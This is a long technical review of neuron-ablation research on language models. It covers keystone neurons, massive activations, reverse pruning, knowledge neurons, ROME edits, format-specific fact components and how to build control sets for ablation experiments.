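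Removing 126 randomly chosen neurons lowered the maths score by 30 points and changed the other three scores by less than two. If a researcher had identified these as maths neurons, the effect would have seemed specific to maths. A more plausible explanation is that long mathematical solutions are easy to disrupt, so general degradation can lower maths scores much more than others. Random removal also hurt Math500 more than the other benchmarks in Qwen3-30B-A3B and in three models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model.

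The researchers removed more and more random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out how many it took to match the harm from removing the keystone set.

| Random neurons removed | MMLU | Math500 | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,408 (0.1%) | 70.5% | 47.8% | 11.98 |
| 8,576 (0.6%) | 57.9% | 22.0% | 14.86 |
| 14,272 (1%) | 49.7% | 13.0% | 19.02 |
| 43,136 (3%) | 21.4% | 0% | 142 |
| 71,936 (5%) | 18.6% | 0% | 447 |
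| 144,064 (10%) | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |

All four benchmark scores reached zero only when the researchers had removed nearly 10% of the neurons at random, or 1,600 times as many as in the keystone set. Zero on all four is a very strict standard for collapse. With 3% removed, the model already scored below chance on MMLU's four-option questions and had lost almost all of its score on the other three benchmarks. Judged by perplexity, removing the keystone neurons did as much damage as removing between 5% and 7% of neurons at random. On any of these measures, it took hundreds of times as many random neurons to do the same harm.

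Removing some neurons damages a model without disabling it completely. When a set of the same size, consisting of neurons with unusually large weights, was removed from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU fell from 75.7% to 45.2% and Math500 from 74.8% to 10.8%, while C4 perplexity rose only from 12.42 to 14.55. Such partial damage is more likely to mislead researchers than a total collapse, because the model still works to some extent.

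The study also complicates the argument that neurons must be specific to a task if changing them improves performance on it. Training only the keystone neurons of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on maths raised the model's Math500 score from 23.6% to 29.8%, although these neurons support every ability tested.

### How one unit can affect every output

Three lines of research from 2024 help explain why ablating a few units can do so much damage. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries of the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. Llama 2 7B has at most four, the largest around 2,600, compared with a median of about 0.2. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear after the second layer and stay nearly constant until the last few layers.

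Sun and colleagues set these four values to zero at the second layer and let the rest of the model run as usual. Perplexity on WikiText went from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Zeroing the same number of typical values had no effect on performance.

Normalisation offers one explanation. Before each block, Llama 2 divides every entry of the stream by the root mean square of all d entries:

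LN(x)ⱼ = gⱼxⱼ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

where gⱼ is a constant learned in training. Consider a simplified stream of 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 2 7B, in which one entry is 2,600 and the others are 0.3. The divisor is about 41. If the large entry becomes zero, the divisor falls to 0.3, and the next block receives values about 135 times larger than usual in every other entry.

Attention can then carry the damage to other tokens. For each token, an attention head distributes weights over that token and the ones before it, and these weights must add up to one. Sun and colleagues found that once massive activations have appeared, most of the weight goes to the tokens that contain them, which are called attention sinks. As *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains, the sinks contribute nearly the same information to every token, so their contribution works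 like a built-in constant. Without the massive activations, the weight must go to other tokens, so heads mix in information from tokens that would normally have little influence. This can happen in every later layer.

Massive activations are entries in the residual stream, not hidden neurons, but a hidden neuron can create one. The neuron adds aᵢvᵢ to the stream, so a high activation and one large number in its output vector together produce a very large entry. Yu and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing certain individual weights in the down-projection, which they called super weights, could severely damage a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) treats these weights as critical in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, but finds that size alone does not identify a super weight. The pattern of unusually large activations in each model family also matters.

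Late neurons can also affect all outputs indirectly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2 7B. Their output vectors have almost no direct effect on any token's score, but they increase the size of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number. This shrinks all the scores in proportion and makes the probabilities more even.

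Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with scores of 2 and 1. The model gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. If removing an entropy neuron doubles the scores to 4 and 2, the probabilities become 88% and 12%. The ranking is the same, but the second token's probability has more than halved. If that token is the correct answer, an experiment that measured only its probability would record a large loss on the target fact, even though the neuron had no connection with that fact. The same research describes "token frequency neurons", which influence how closely the model's predictions follow the overall frequency of each token. Removing one could shift the balance between common and rare tokens in any context.

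It is less clear whether these mechanisms explain the critical neurons in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, though one result fits the normalisation account well. Zeroing the seven critical units in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct raised perplexity from 5.54 to 3.85 million, but reversing their signs raised it only to 25.8. The normalisation formula squares each entry, so it depends on the entry's size, not its sign.

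The researchers argue against this explanation. They report that their normalisation measure changed by exactly zero on average after ablation, and that removing normalisation from any one layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct did not prevent the collapse. Neither test is decisive. The model's activations clearly changed, so an average change of exactly zero is surprising and may mean that the researchers measured something normalisation holds constant. Removing normalisation from one layer leaves it in all the others. The researchers say that a link with attention sinks deserves further study.

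Keystone neurons seem to work differently from massive activations. When Sun and colleagues replaced massive activations with their averages, Llama 2 7B performed as well as before. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* reports that when keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were replaced with their averages, all four benchmark scores still fell to zero. The tests differ because Sun and colleagues fixed values at particular tokens, while the keystone experiment used constant values throughout the response. But the result suggests that keystone neurons carry information that changes from token to token.

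### Reverse pruning

A total collapse should be easy to notice, but it can be hard to tell whether an ablation has caused one. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, looked for task-specific neurons in versions of Qwen2.5 trained for maths or coding, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They gave each hidden neuron the score

S = (μ_target − μ_other) / σ

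where μ_target is its average activation size on the target task, μ_other is its average on other tasks, and σ is its standard deviation across all prompts. For the maths models, the target task was school maths problems. The other tasks were questions about short passages and everyday conversation.

Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of neurons lowered the 7B maths model's accuracy only from 94.5% to 92.2%. Siam and colleagues then removed the highest-scoring neurons instead, which they call reverse pruning. The models were close to failure with 5% removed and lost all accuracy on the target task at about 10%. Their output was often endless repetition or meaningless text. Siam and colleagues interpret this as strong evidence of task-specific neurons.

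A model that had lost only its mathematical ability should still be able to write a coherent wrong answer, so meaningless text looks more like a broken model than a loss of maths. The ablation was also very large, at about 54,000 neurons in each 7B model.

However, Siam and colleagues did test other tasks after reverse pruning, using 200 questions about passages and 200 conversational prompts. They report that performance stayed relatively stable, and that removing the lowest-scoring neurons harmed these tasks more. They explain that reverse pruning mostly spares the neurons that the other tasks use. A uniform collapse could not easily produce this reversal, so the reversal supports their interpretation better than the collapse on maths and coding does.

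The weakness is how they measured performance. They used automated measures of how similar the pruned model's responses were in meaning to the original model's, but did not check whether the answers were correct. A fluent response on the right subject could score well even if it was wrong. They also did not measure perplexity on ordinary text.

Alternatively, reverse pruning may have damaged long, structured responses of any kind. Answers about a passage and conversational replies are usually shorter and simpler than worked solutions or programs. Testing the maths models on coding, and the coding models on maths, would have helped settle this. Siam and colleagues excluded those combinations because the two skills may share underlying structures. That is a good reason not to treat one as irrelevant text when selecting neurons for the other, but the exclusion also removed the most demanding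 off-target tests.

Their other results show that long responses are easily disrupted. After they removed the lowest-scoring 30% of neurons, the 7B maths model got 68.7% of problems right, but it repeated itself endlessly or failed to stop on 99.7% of all problems, often after giving the correct answer. These neurons were the least associated with maths, so at least some of the disruption was general.

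The selection score could also select general-purpose neurons. Suppose neuron A averages 10 on maths and 9.5 on other text, with a standard deviation of 0.3, while neuron B averages 0.6 on maths and 0.1 on other text, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A scores 1.67 and B scores 1, so the method would remove A first, although A is very active on everything and B is active mainly on maths. Neuron A resembles the keystone neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had high average activations that varied little. Siam and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures differences in activation and not how useful a neuron is, but they do not report whether they removed any neurons like A.

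### The reply: such neurons are few

Someone who believes in task-specific neurons can accept that keystone and critical neurons exist. The keystone set in Llama-3.1-8B contains only 30 of about 1.2 million neurons, so a given targeted set may not include any of them. Removing critical neurons by chance is even less likely to explain a collapse, because the model can often still work unless the whole group is missing. A random tenth of a model's neurons would contain all of a critical group of four only about once in 10,000 draws.

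Several experiments that support task-specific neurons show little sign of a collapse. Liu and colleagues removed up to 50,000 neurons for one relation, and accuracy on the other relations rarely came close to zero. Yona and colleagues excluded entity neurons whose suppression made the model collapse. In both cases, the removal of neurons that the whole model depends on is a poor explanation for the losses on the target.

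The weakness of this reply is that targeted neurons are not chosen at random, and attribution scores can be high for neurons that matter to every task. Ablation can also damage a model without disabling it completely, as the neurons with large weights in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show. Li and Subramani's work on circuit parts shared by several tasks suggests another way a targeted ablation can affect more than its target.

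Researchers can test part of the disagreement. Finding a model's keystone neurons requires only four prompts and a series of ablations. Researchers could then restore any that appear in the targeted set and repeat the experiment. If performance on the target task recovered, the original drop would have depended on keystone neurons. If it did not, the remaining neurons could still be ones that many tasks use, so researchers would also need to measure the damage to other tasks.

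## The case that selective damage does not show storage

Suppose researchers make those measurements and find that switching off a small set of neurons stops a model from naming the capital of France, while its other answers and its ordinary prose stay as good as before. Proponents of the third view accept this result but dispute the usual conclusion that the neurons hold the fact.

The strongest form of this view is that selective damage shows where researchers can disrupt an answer, and that several arrangements inside a model would produce the same damage. The neurons might pass on an answer that earlier layers have worked out. They might matter only for certain phrasings of the question. Or they might track which words tend to occur together, which is enough to produce "Paris" here but isn't knowledge of the capital.

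This view is compatible with much of the case for task-specific neurons, since a neuron can help a model recall a fact without storing it. The difference matters in practice when someone wants to correct or delete the fact and needs to know whether changing those neurons will be enough.

### Neurons for singular and plural

If Dai and colleagues' procedure finds neurons just as readily for things nobody would call facts, being picked by it is weak evidence that a neuron stores facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* tests whether it does, using grammar, in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The test uses sentence pairs from BLiMP, in which one sentence is correct and the other differs by a single grammatical error, such as "that horses" instead of "those horses".

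In the main experiment, BERT had to fill in the determiner (this, that, these or those). The researchers placed each of 283 determiner-noun combinations in 1,000 different sentences. They then searched for neurons using the same attribution score and cutoffs that Dai and colleagues had used for facts.

One neuron in BERT's tenth layer was on the list for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another, in the eleventh layer, showed the opposite pattern, though it missed some of the singular combinations. When the researchers zeroed the tenth-layer neuron, BERT became less likely to choose plural words, including "two", "both" and "several", which the search had not used. Most singular words became more likely, and the probabilities of words that fit either number changed much less.

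The study measures these changes relative to the smaller of the two probabilities:

change = (p_after − p_before) / min(p_after, p_before)

A fall can therefore exceed 100%. In the reported example, "this" rose by 316% and "that" by 208%, while "these" fell by 124% and "those" by 158%. In ordinary terms, the probability of "this" roughly quadrupled and that of "these" fell by slightly more than half.

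Even so, the edit rarely changed which determiner BERT preferred. On four versions of the test, BERT preferred the correct determiner in 97% to 100% of cases before the edit and in 94% to 97% afterwards. The probabilities could shift without reversing the preference because the correct word is usually much more likely to begin with. If "those" were 50 times as likely as "that", changes of this size would still leave it about six times as likely. The researchers conclude that information is concentrated in these neurons but that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

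They also argue that the plural neuron does not follow the grammatical rule. Zeroing it made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered" occurs more often with plurals but can also describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". They therefore describe what MLP blocks hold as "token expression patterns", which often resemble a linguistic category without matching it exactly.

Whether grammar and facts really behave alike depends on the model. To compare them, the researchers measured how similar the attribution scores were from one prompt to the next. They scaled each prompt's scores to the same length, placed all n sets side by side in a matrix, and calculated

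R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

where σ₁ is the matrix's largest singular value. The result is 1 if every prompt gives the same pattern and 0 if the patterns have nothing in common. In BERT, the agreement tests scored between 0.55 and 0.67, well inside the range for factual relations, which ran from 0.21 to 0.87. The neurons for both were also in the same top layers. In GPT-2, however, the four agreement tests scored between 0.15 and 0.24, below every one of the factual relations. The parallel is therefore strong in BERT and doubtful in GPT-2.

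The researchers also chose the pair of number neurons partly by hand. Another neuron made the list for about nine in ten combinations with "this" or "that", more often than the chosen singular neuron. They left it out because zeroing it did not separate singular words from plural. For other kinds of agreement, they also first listed the neurons that came up often and then checked which ones changed the model's behaviour when suppressed. This shows that number neurons exist, but not that a high attribution score reliably finds them. Suppression also had weaker effects in Llama 2, which the researchers attributed to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

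Someone who believes in task-specific neurons can take most of this as support, because a neuron that shifts BERT between singular and plural serves a particular skill. They can also say that a model's grasp of grammar is a kind of knowledge. The case of "scattered" is the better argument against them, since it suggests that the neuron tracks something looser than a rule or a fact.

### Whether an edit changes the fact or the wording

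If a set of weights stores a fact, changing those weights should change every answer that depends on the fact. For example, if the change makes a model answer that Rome is the capital of Canada, the model should also answer that Canada's capital is Rome, however the question is worded.

The same researchers tested this on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that rewrites a fact by changing the weights of an MLP block in the middle of the model. In addition to the usual checks, they required that an edit to a one-to-one relation also hold in reverse (symmetry), and that an edit still hold when a word is replaced with a synonym.

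An edit can change a model's answer to one prompt without changing its answers to related prompts. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit changed the person to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer. The model then recommended a lawyer for "my toothache" but a dentist for "my tooth pain". A larger test of 937 edits involving capitals checked for symmetry, meaning whether the answer to the reversed prompt changed too. Another test, with 568 cases, changed someone's field of work, for instance from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the model now gave "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher". The edits nearly always worked on the original prompt but much less often on either new test.

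The symmetry test is the weaker of the two. The model has still learned that Rome is Italy's capital, so there is good reason for it to keep giving the old answer. Unedited models also have trouble with reversal. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) cites earlier evidence that a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". A failed reversal may therefore reflect how language models learn facts in general, rather than show that ROME changed the wrong place. The synonym failures are harder to explain this way, because "toothache" and "tooth pain" should get the same answer without any reversal.

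ROME edits the middle layers because of results from causal tracing, in which researchers add noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model gets the answer wrong, then restore one hidden state at a time to see which restoration brings the right answer back. The original tracing work found that MLP blocks mattered most in the middle layers and attention mattered most in later ones. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* finds no such clear division for grammatical agreement, and reports that many individual facts lack it too.

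In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that where tracing located a fact was a poor guide to where an edit would succeed, and that edits could work in layers tracing had not singled out. If researchers can rewrite an answer by editing a place where the evidence does not locate the fact, then changing an answer by ablating a set of neurons does not prove that the fact was stored there.

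### High scores for the same neurons on nearly every fact

*Darkness Visible*, a 2026 preprint by a single researcher, makes a more direct challenge, arguing that neurons with high attribution scores steer the output in general and store no facts. Its experiments cover only the 3,072 neurons in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small. The preprint labels 27 of them "routing" neurons. Some are active on most text, and others push the prediction towards common words such as "the", "in" and "and".

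For each of 20 factual prompts, the researcher listed the 20 neurons in this block with the highest attribution scores. On average, 7.3 of the 20 were routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. The preprint acknowledges that chance is a weak baseline here, because routing neurons strongly influence the output and attribution selects for influence. It puts more weight on the finding that eight neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, even though the prompts had answers as different as Paris and Jupiter.

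Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons then made the correct answer more likely, by 8.0 percentage points on average. The individual changes ranged from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 24.3. According to the preprint, attention has already put the answer into the residual stream by the last layer, while these neurons push the prediction towards common words, so removing them makes the answer more likely. They are still slightly useful for other text, since zeroing 20 of the routing neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 31.79 to 32.44.

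The rise is odd because zeroing any one neuron with a high positive attribution score should lower the probability of the correct answer. The neurons may interact, so that removing 20 together has a different effect from removing each one alone. Alternatively, the ranking may have ignored the sign of the scores, in which case the lists would include neurons that lower the probability of the correct answer. The preprint describes the chosen neurons only as having high influence, which would fit either explanation. If the second is right, the result is little evidence about Dai and colleagues' neurons, which they chose because they supported the answer.

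The overlap conflicts with the 0.09 neurons that Dai and colleagues found in common between facts from different relations. Pairs of the GPT-2 lists share an average of at least five neurons, counting only the eight that recur. But the preprint did not repeat the full original procedure. It took a fixed number of neurons per prompt and describes no step that compares several phrasings of the same fact.

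That missing step probably isn't the main reason for the difference, since comparing phrasings does not exclude neurons that score high on everything. The cutoff may matter more. Dai and colleagues set theirs relative to the highest score in the whole model, whereas a fixed list of 20 neurons from one layer can include some that score far below it. The models also differ, and the preprint does not settle whether BERT's knowledge neurons store facts. The grammar experiment suggests that BERT's high-scoring neurons are not the same for everything, since the plural neuron never made the list for a singular determiner.

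The preprint also offers some evidence about where GPT-2's facts are. For 160 factual prompts, the researcher added up the contributions of the roughly 3,040 other neurons in the last block to see whether they could produce the answer alone. The correct word reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. "Second" ranked first as the completion of "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd as the capital of France. The researcher also copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt to another's. This failed to transfer the capital in all five pairs tried, though five pairs are too few to be strong evidence.

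These results make it unlikely that the last block of GPT-2 Small supplies capitals on its own. Other MLP blocks could still hold facts, and the preprint accepts earlier findings that blocks in the middle layers promote correct answers. The preprint's prediction that deeper models have the same kind of routing in their last layer is untested.

### One fact in several question formats

Most ablation studies test recall of a fact in one way. Dai and colleagues varied the wording, but every prompt was a sentence with a blank. Elhelo and colleagues varied how the model had to use the fact. In their study, a model might answer an open question about France's capital, fill in a blank, choose from four cities, reject a wrong city, or judge whether a statement is true. Some prompts required two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a landmark stands.

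They first looked for small sets of components that matter for one fact in one format. Instead of ranking neurons by attribution, they trained a mask that decides which MLP neurons and attention heads to switch off. Training adjusts the mask to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = L_necessity + L_sufficiency + L_specificity + 10 · L_sparsity

The necessity term is low when switching off the chosen components brings the probability of the correct answer down to chance. To measure sufficiency, the researchers replace the subject of the prompt with meaningless letters, so that the prompt no longer identifies the country, and then insert the chosen components' activations from the intact prompt. The sufficiency term is low when this restores the correct answer. The specificity term penalises any effect on the same fact in other formats or on other facts in the same format, and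 the sparsity term favours small sets of components.

For formats such as multiple choice, Elhelo and colleagues also trained the mask to raise the probability of the wrong options. A successful ablation should then make the model choose a wrong answer rather than lose the ability to answer multiple-choice questions, which is one form of general degradation.

The main experiments covered five relations in OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B. In OLMo-2-7B, for the official languages of countries, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format changed by no more than 8%. Inserting the set's activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost by hiding the subject. All of these tests used phrasings that were not used in training. The pattern was similar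 for the other models and relations, and in Gemma-2-27B, where accuracy on the target dropped by 10% to 93%.

Elhelo and colleagues did not allow the sets for one fact to overlap. To check whether this rule had produced the separation, they trained the masks again without it. They measured overlap as the number of components two sets share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.05 for neurons, compared with 0.004 for random neurons from the same layers. At an overlap of 0.05, two sets of 100 neurons would share nine or ten. The sets therefore overlapped more than random ones but were still mostly different.

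These results count against the simple view that a model keeps each fact in one place and has separate machinery for each format to read it out. Neither of that view's two predictions matched the results.

| Components switched off | Same fact, other formats | Other facts, same format |
|---|---|---|
| The shared store for the fact | Large drop | Little change |
| The machinery for reading out one format | Little change | Large drop |
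| The sets Elhelo and colleagues found | Little change | Little change |

A researcher who tested only open questions would see a large drop for France and almost none for other countries, and might conclude that the ablation had removed France's capital from the model. Testing the other formats too would show that the ablation had not removed it.

The experiment does not rule out a partly shared store, because the specificity term steers the search away from anything that several formats share. Switching off such a store would be penalized, so the search would select the parts specific to one format instead. Elhelo and colleagues note that for some facts this term restricts how far the mask can suppress the target. The smaller drops may therefore mean that much of what supports those answers is shared. Formats that involve judging or choosing were harder to isolate than those where the model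 produces the answer itself.

The components might instead fetch a fact from somewhere else. They would have to be specific to both the fact and the format, and Elhelo and colleagues reply that such components already encode which fact they fetch, so the distinction between storing and fetching does not affect their conclusion. The distinction still matters for the question of storage, because a component could encode that the question is about France's capital without encoding Paris. Inserting its activations would then restore the subject, and a later layer could supply the city.

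Evidence from training supports the idea that facts are partly tied to formats. Elhelo and colleagues tested 105 checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3-7B. If all formats draw on one store, a fact the model can already retrieve in one format should be available in another as soon as the model learns to handle that second format. It was not available in 47.9% of 1,031 cases, or in 50.3% of cases for a 32-billion-parameter model.

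A simpler explanation for some of these failures may be that choosing Paris from four cities takes less knowledge than producing it unaided, so a weak trace in a shared store could be enough for choosing but not for producing. The direction of the failures fits this explanation. Facts that the smaller model first learned to pick out or judge carried over to most other formats 3% to 42% of the time, while facts it could already produce carried over 40% to 90% of the time.

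In Gemma-2-9B, switching off the set for a landmark's country reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model had to answer immediately, but by only 12% to 30% when it could write out its reasoning first. This is the most telling result about storage, because it shows that much of the knowledge was still in the model after the ablation. Switching off a set belonging to a different format reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned first than when it answered immediately, which suggests that reasoning draws on several of these sets.

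### Facts with a backup

A model could also hold the same fact more than once within a single format. In 2023, Yuheng Chen and colleagues described sets of neurons that can each support a fact when the others are missing, which they called "degenerate knowledge neurons". If sets A and B each produce the right answer, switching off either one alone changes nothing, but the model fails when both are off.

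Ablating only A would wrongly suggest that A has nothing to do with the fact. Attribution would be misleading in the same way, because it scores each neuron separately and a perfect backup would hide the effect of losing one. If an earlier ablation had already disabled A, B would look like the only place the fact is stored. Real backups are likely to be partial, so researchers would see a moderate drop in performance and could not tell how much of the fact's storage they had disabled.

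This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that, for most of the facts they examined, Llama 2 failed only when two groups of neurons were both ablated. Their own explanation, that many neurons each contribute a little, fits equally well. The two explanations are hard to distinguish by ablation alone, because both predict that damage appears only after enough neurons are ablated.

In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) suggest that it may be too rigid to assume that researchers can trace each fact to a few knowledge neurons. Elhelo and colleagues distinguish their sets of components from plain backups, since interchangeable copies would not each be necessary for a different format. But they did not count how many sets support a fact within one format. They suggest repeating the search without the components already found, which would show whether others can take over.

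### The reply: control is useful whatever the neurons store

Defenders of task-specific neurons can accept much of this and reply that storage was never the main point. If changing a known set of neurons reliably changes one behaviour and no others, researchers can use those neurons to correct an error or suppress an unwanted response, wherever the information originally came from. By this standard, the number neurons in BERT are useful even if they follow word frequencies. So is an entity neuron that makes a model answer questions about a person not named in the prompt, as in the work of Yona and colleagues.

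The defenders' reply is a good answer to anyone who treats an ablation as worthless unless it finds where something is stored. But several of the results above count against control as much as against storage. Zeroing the plural neuron seldom changed BERT's choice of word. An edit that makes a model recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, but not for tooth pain, does not give the researcher control over the model's advice. The reply is therefore strongest for interventions that work across wordings and formats, but storage is also a more plausible explanation for those.

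Deleting information is the hardest case for the reply. If a developer wants a model to stop revealing something, making direct questions fail is not enough. Elhelo and colleagues warn that removing a fact in one format may leave it intact in others, or recoverable when the model reasons step by step. The developer therefore still needs to know what is stored in the model.

Critics of the storage claim also disagree about how much a better understanding of models would help researchers change their behaviour. Hase and colleagues concluded that it may not always show the best way to do so. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* disagrees, and attributes the poor results to methods that change only MLP blocks. It expects better control once researchers can trace the whole circuit behind an answer, including attention, but acknowledges that existing ways of finding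 circuits are improvised and cover only a few tasks.

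## Control neurons and replacement values

All three views start from the same observation, that performance on the target task falls after an ablation. How to interpret the fall depends on how much damage another ablation of the same size would have done. It also depends on the value that replaces each activation, because an unusual value can itself cause damage.

A simple equation helps to compare the possible controls. Suppose that ablating a set of neurons S lowers performance on task A by

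D_A(S) = G(S) + T_A(S)

where G is general damage, which affects every task, and T_A is the additional damage to task A. Real damage is messier, since some tasks are more fragile than others and the two parts may interact. But selectivity is a claim about T_A, and researchers measure only the sum.

In the invented example, ablation Y had a much larger effect than ablating random neurons, although most of that effect looked like general damage. Random sets reveal little about G(S) because most of them do little damage of either kind. Testing more of them makes the difference more certain but doesn't show how much of it comes from G and how much from T_A. A larger effect than random ablation therefore shows that the neurons are important, but not whether they are selective.

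### Random units in the right place

The weakest control ablates an equal number of units chosen at random from the whole model. It rules out only the possibility that ablating that many units of any kind would have the same effect.

The effect of damage can depend heavily on which layer it is in. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added noise to one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images, and asked it to name pictures. Across all noise settings, the model named 20.2% of the pictures correctly when the noise was in the first of its 40 layers, and 71.9% when it was in the last. Ablating a targeted set made up mostly of early units could therefore do more damage than ablating random units from the whole model, simply because the targeted units are in earlier layers.

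The type of control unit matters as well. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* tested 12-layer GPT-2 models trained on English and one of 15 other languages. To pass the grammar test, a model had to give the correct sentence in each BLiMP pair the higher probability. The researchers zeroed the 5% of units whose activations were most reliably larger on correct sentences, then compared the effect with that of zeroing each of five random draws of the same type of unit.

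Zeroing the selected neurons in the attention and MLP blocks lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random neurons. Zeroing the selected hidden states did practically the same damage as zeroing random ones. A hidden state here is one entry of the residual stream at the end of a layer, so zeroing it deletes everything that earlier layers have added to it, while zeroing a neuron removes a single contribution. If the researchers had compared the selected hidden states with random neurons, they might have found a difference and attributed it to grammar.

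A better control draws random units from the same layers and of the same type as the targeted ones, which rules out position and type as explanations. The neurons in the crosslinguistic experiment pass the comparison by type, which shows that they matter to the grammar test, but not that they matter more to grammar than to other uses of English.

The number of random draws also limits the conclusion. If k of n random sets do at least as much damage as the targeted set, the usual estimate of the p-value is

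p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With five draws, p cannot fall below 0.17, even if the targeted set does more damage than any of them. With Huang's 1,000 draws, it can reach 0.001. The crosslinguistic experiment averaged over 67 kinds of grammatical contrast and all 15 languages, so its comparison is steadier than five draws on a single task would be.

### When random units do just as well

Yang and colleagues also report a case in which targeting made little difference. They tried to reproduce the mistakes of 278 people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Each person had named 175 pictures, and the researchers sorted the answers into seven categories, such as correct answers, related words, invented words and no response. They then looked for a layer, a share of its units and a noise level that would make LLaVA produce a similar mixture. They accepted a match if at least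 six of the seven counts differed from the person's by no more than people's own scores vary between two sittings.

To test whether the choice of units mattered, the researchers ranked the units in each layer by how much their responses varied across the pictures, and added noise to the top-ranked ones. This reproduced the profiles of 58.3% of patients, versus 59.4% for the comparison set. The fit therefore depended mainly on the layer and the amount of noise, with little sign that the particular units mattered.

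The supplement gives a matching rate of 59.4% over all 50 random seeds and 62.9% over a subsample of 20. The test of top-ranked units used 20 seeds, so the appropriate gap may be closer to five points than to one. The paper also describes the comparison set both as noise across the full layer and as random subsets of equal size.

Overlap between the top-ranked and random sets further weakens the test. Most of the best-fitting settings that Yang and colleagues list for individual patients alter at least half of a layer's units. If each set contains 70% of the layer, the random set will include about 70% of the top-ranked units, so the two ablations will be largely the same. The ranking also did not compare picture naming with any other task, so it may have missed the units that matter most to naming. The result is good evidence against attributing these matches to special naming units, but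 it does little to show that no such units exist.

### Units that are equally active

An activity-matched control corrects for the fact that many random neurons are almost inactive on any given prompt. It compares neurons whose contributions to the residual stream are equally large. The size of neuron i's contribution, aᵢvᵢ, is

|aᵢ| · ‖vᵢ‖

where ‖vᵢ‖ is the length of the neuron's output vector. For each targeted neuron, a researcher can choose an untargeted one in the same layer whose contribution has about the same size on the target prompts. Matching on other text would not be enough, because a neuron can be very active elsewhere and silent on questions about capital cities.

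Comparing the targeted neurons with control neurons whose contributions are equally large tests whether removing any contributions of that size would do the same harm. Dai and colleagues used a rougher version of this control when they compared knowledge neurons with strongly active ones. If ablating the targeted neurons still does more damage, the direction or timing of their contributions matters to the task, though the same contributions could matter to many other tasks too.

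The control can also fail in the opposite direction. Keystone neurons are highly active on all kinds of prompts, so a control set matched on activity can include some of them. Ablating that set would then do enormous damage and make a selective set look unimportant by comparison. Researchers can guard against this by building several activity-matched sets and reporting each set's results separately, since an average would hide a single disastrous set.

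### Units selected for another task

Some selection methods may pick mostly the same influential neurons for every task. To check whether neurons selected for task A are specific to it, researchers can run the same procedure on task B and measure how ablating B's neurons affects performance on A. If the damage is similar to that from ablating A's neurons, the procedure has found neurons that are important but not specific to A. Yona and colleagues used this control when they activated the neuron for a different person or place.

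In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the two tasks correspond to two forms of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in broken grammar but understand relatively well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained copies of a model on transcripts from each group and, for each unit, added up the size of every weight multiplied by its gradient over the course of training. The units with the highest totals became the Broca and Wernicke units.

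Wang and colleagues damaged between 0.5% and 2% of the units in two language models. In OLMo, an ordinary dense model, the units were neurons. In OLMoE, they were whole experts, the 64 smaller networks that make up each MLP block. OLMoE uses only eight experts per layer for each token. Wang and colleagues gave the models the parts of a clinical aphasia test that work as text. The test gives a score out of 100, and a score below 93.8 indicates aphasia. The undamaged models scored between 94.0 and 94.8.

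Random damage lowered the score, and equal amounts of targeted damage lowered it further. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke curves converged at low scores as the damage grew. In OLMoE, the curves separated because damage to the Wernicke experts lowered the score faster. Wang and colleagues conclude that language functions overlap in the dense model, while the division into experts keeps them more distinct.

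The OLMo result shows that ablating a chosen set of units can do more harm than ablating random units, yet be indistinguishable from ablating a set chosen for something else. But the overall score combines speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so two models could reach the same total with quite different impairments. The convergence of the scores therefore does not prove that the Broca and Wernicke units do the same job. For the same reason, the separation in OLMoE shows that ablating one set did more harm, but not that it did a different kind of harm. Separate curves for the four parts of the test would be much more informative.

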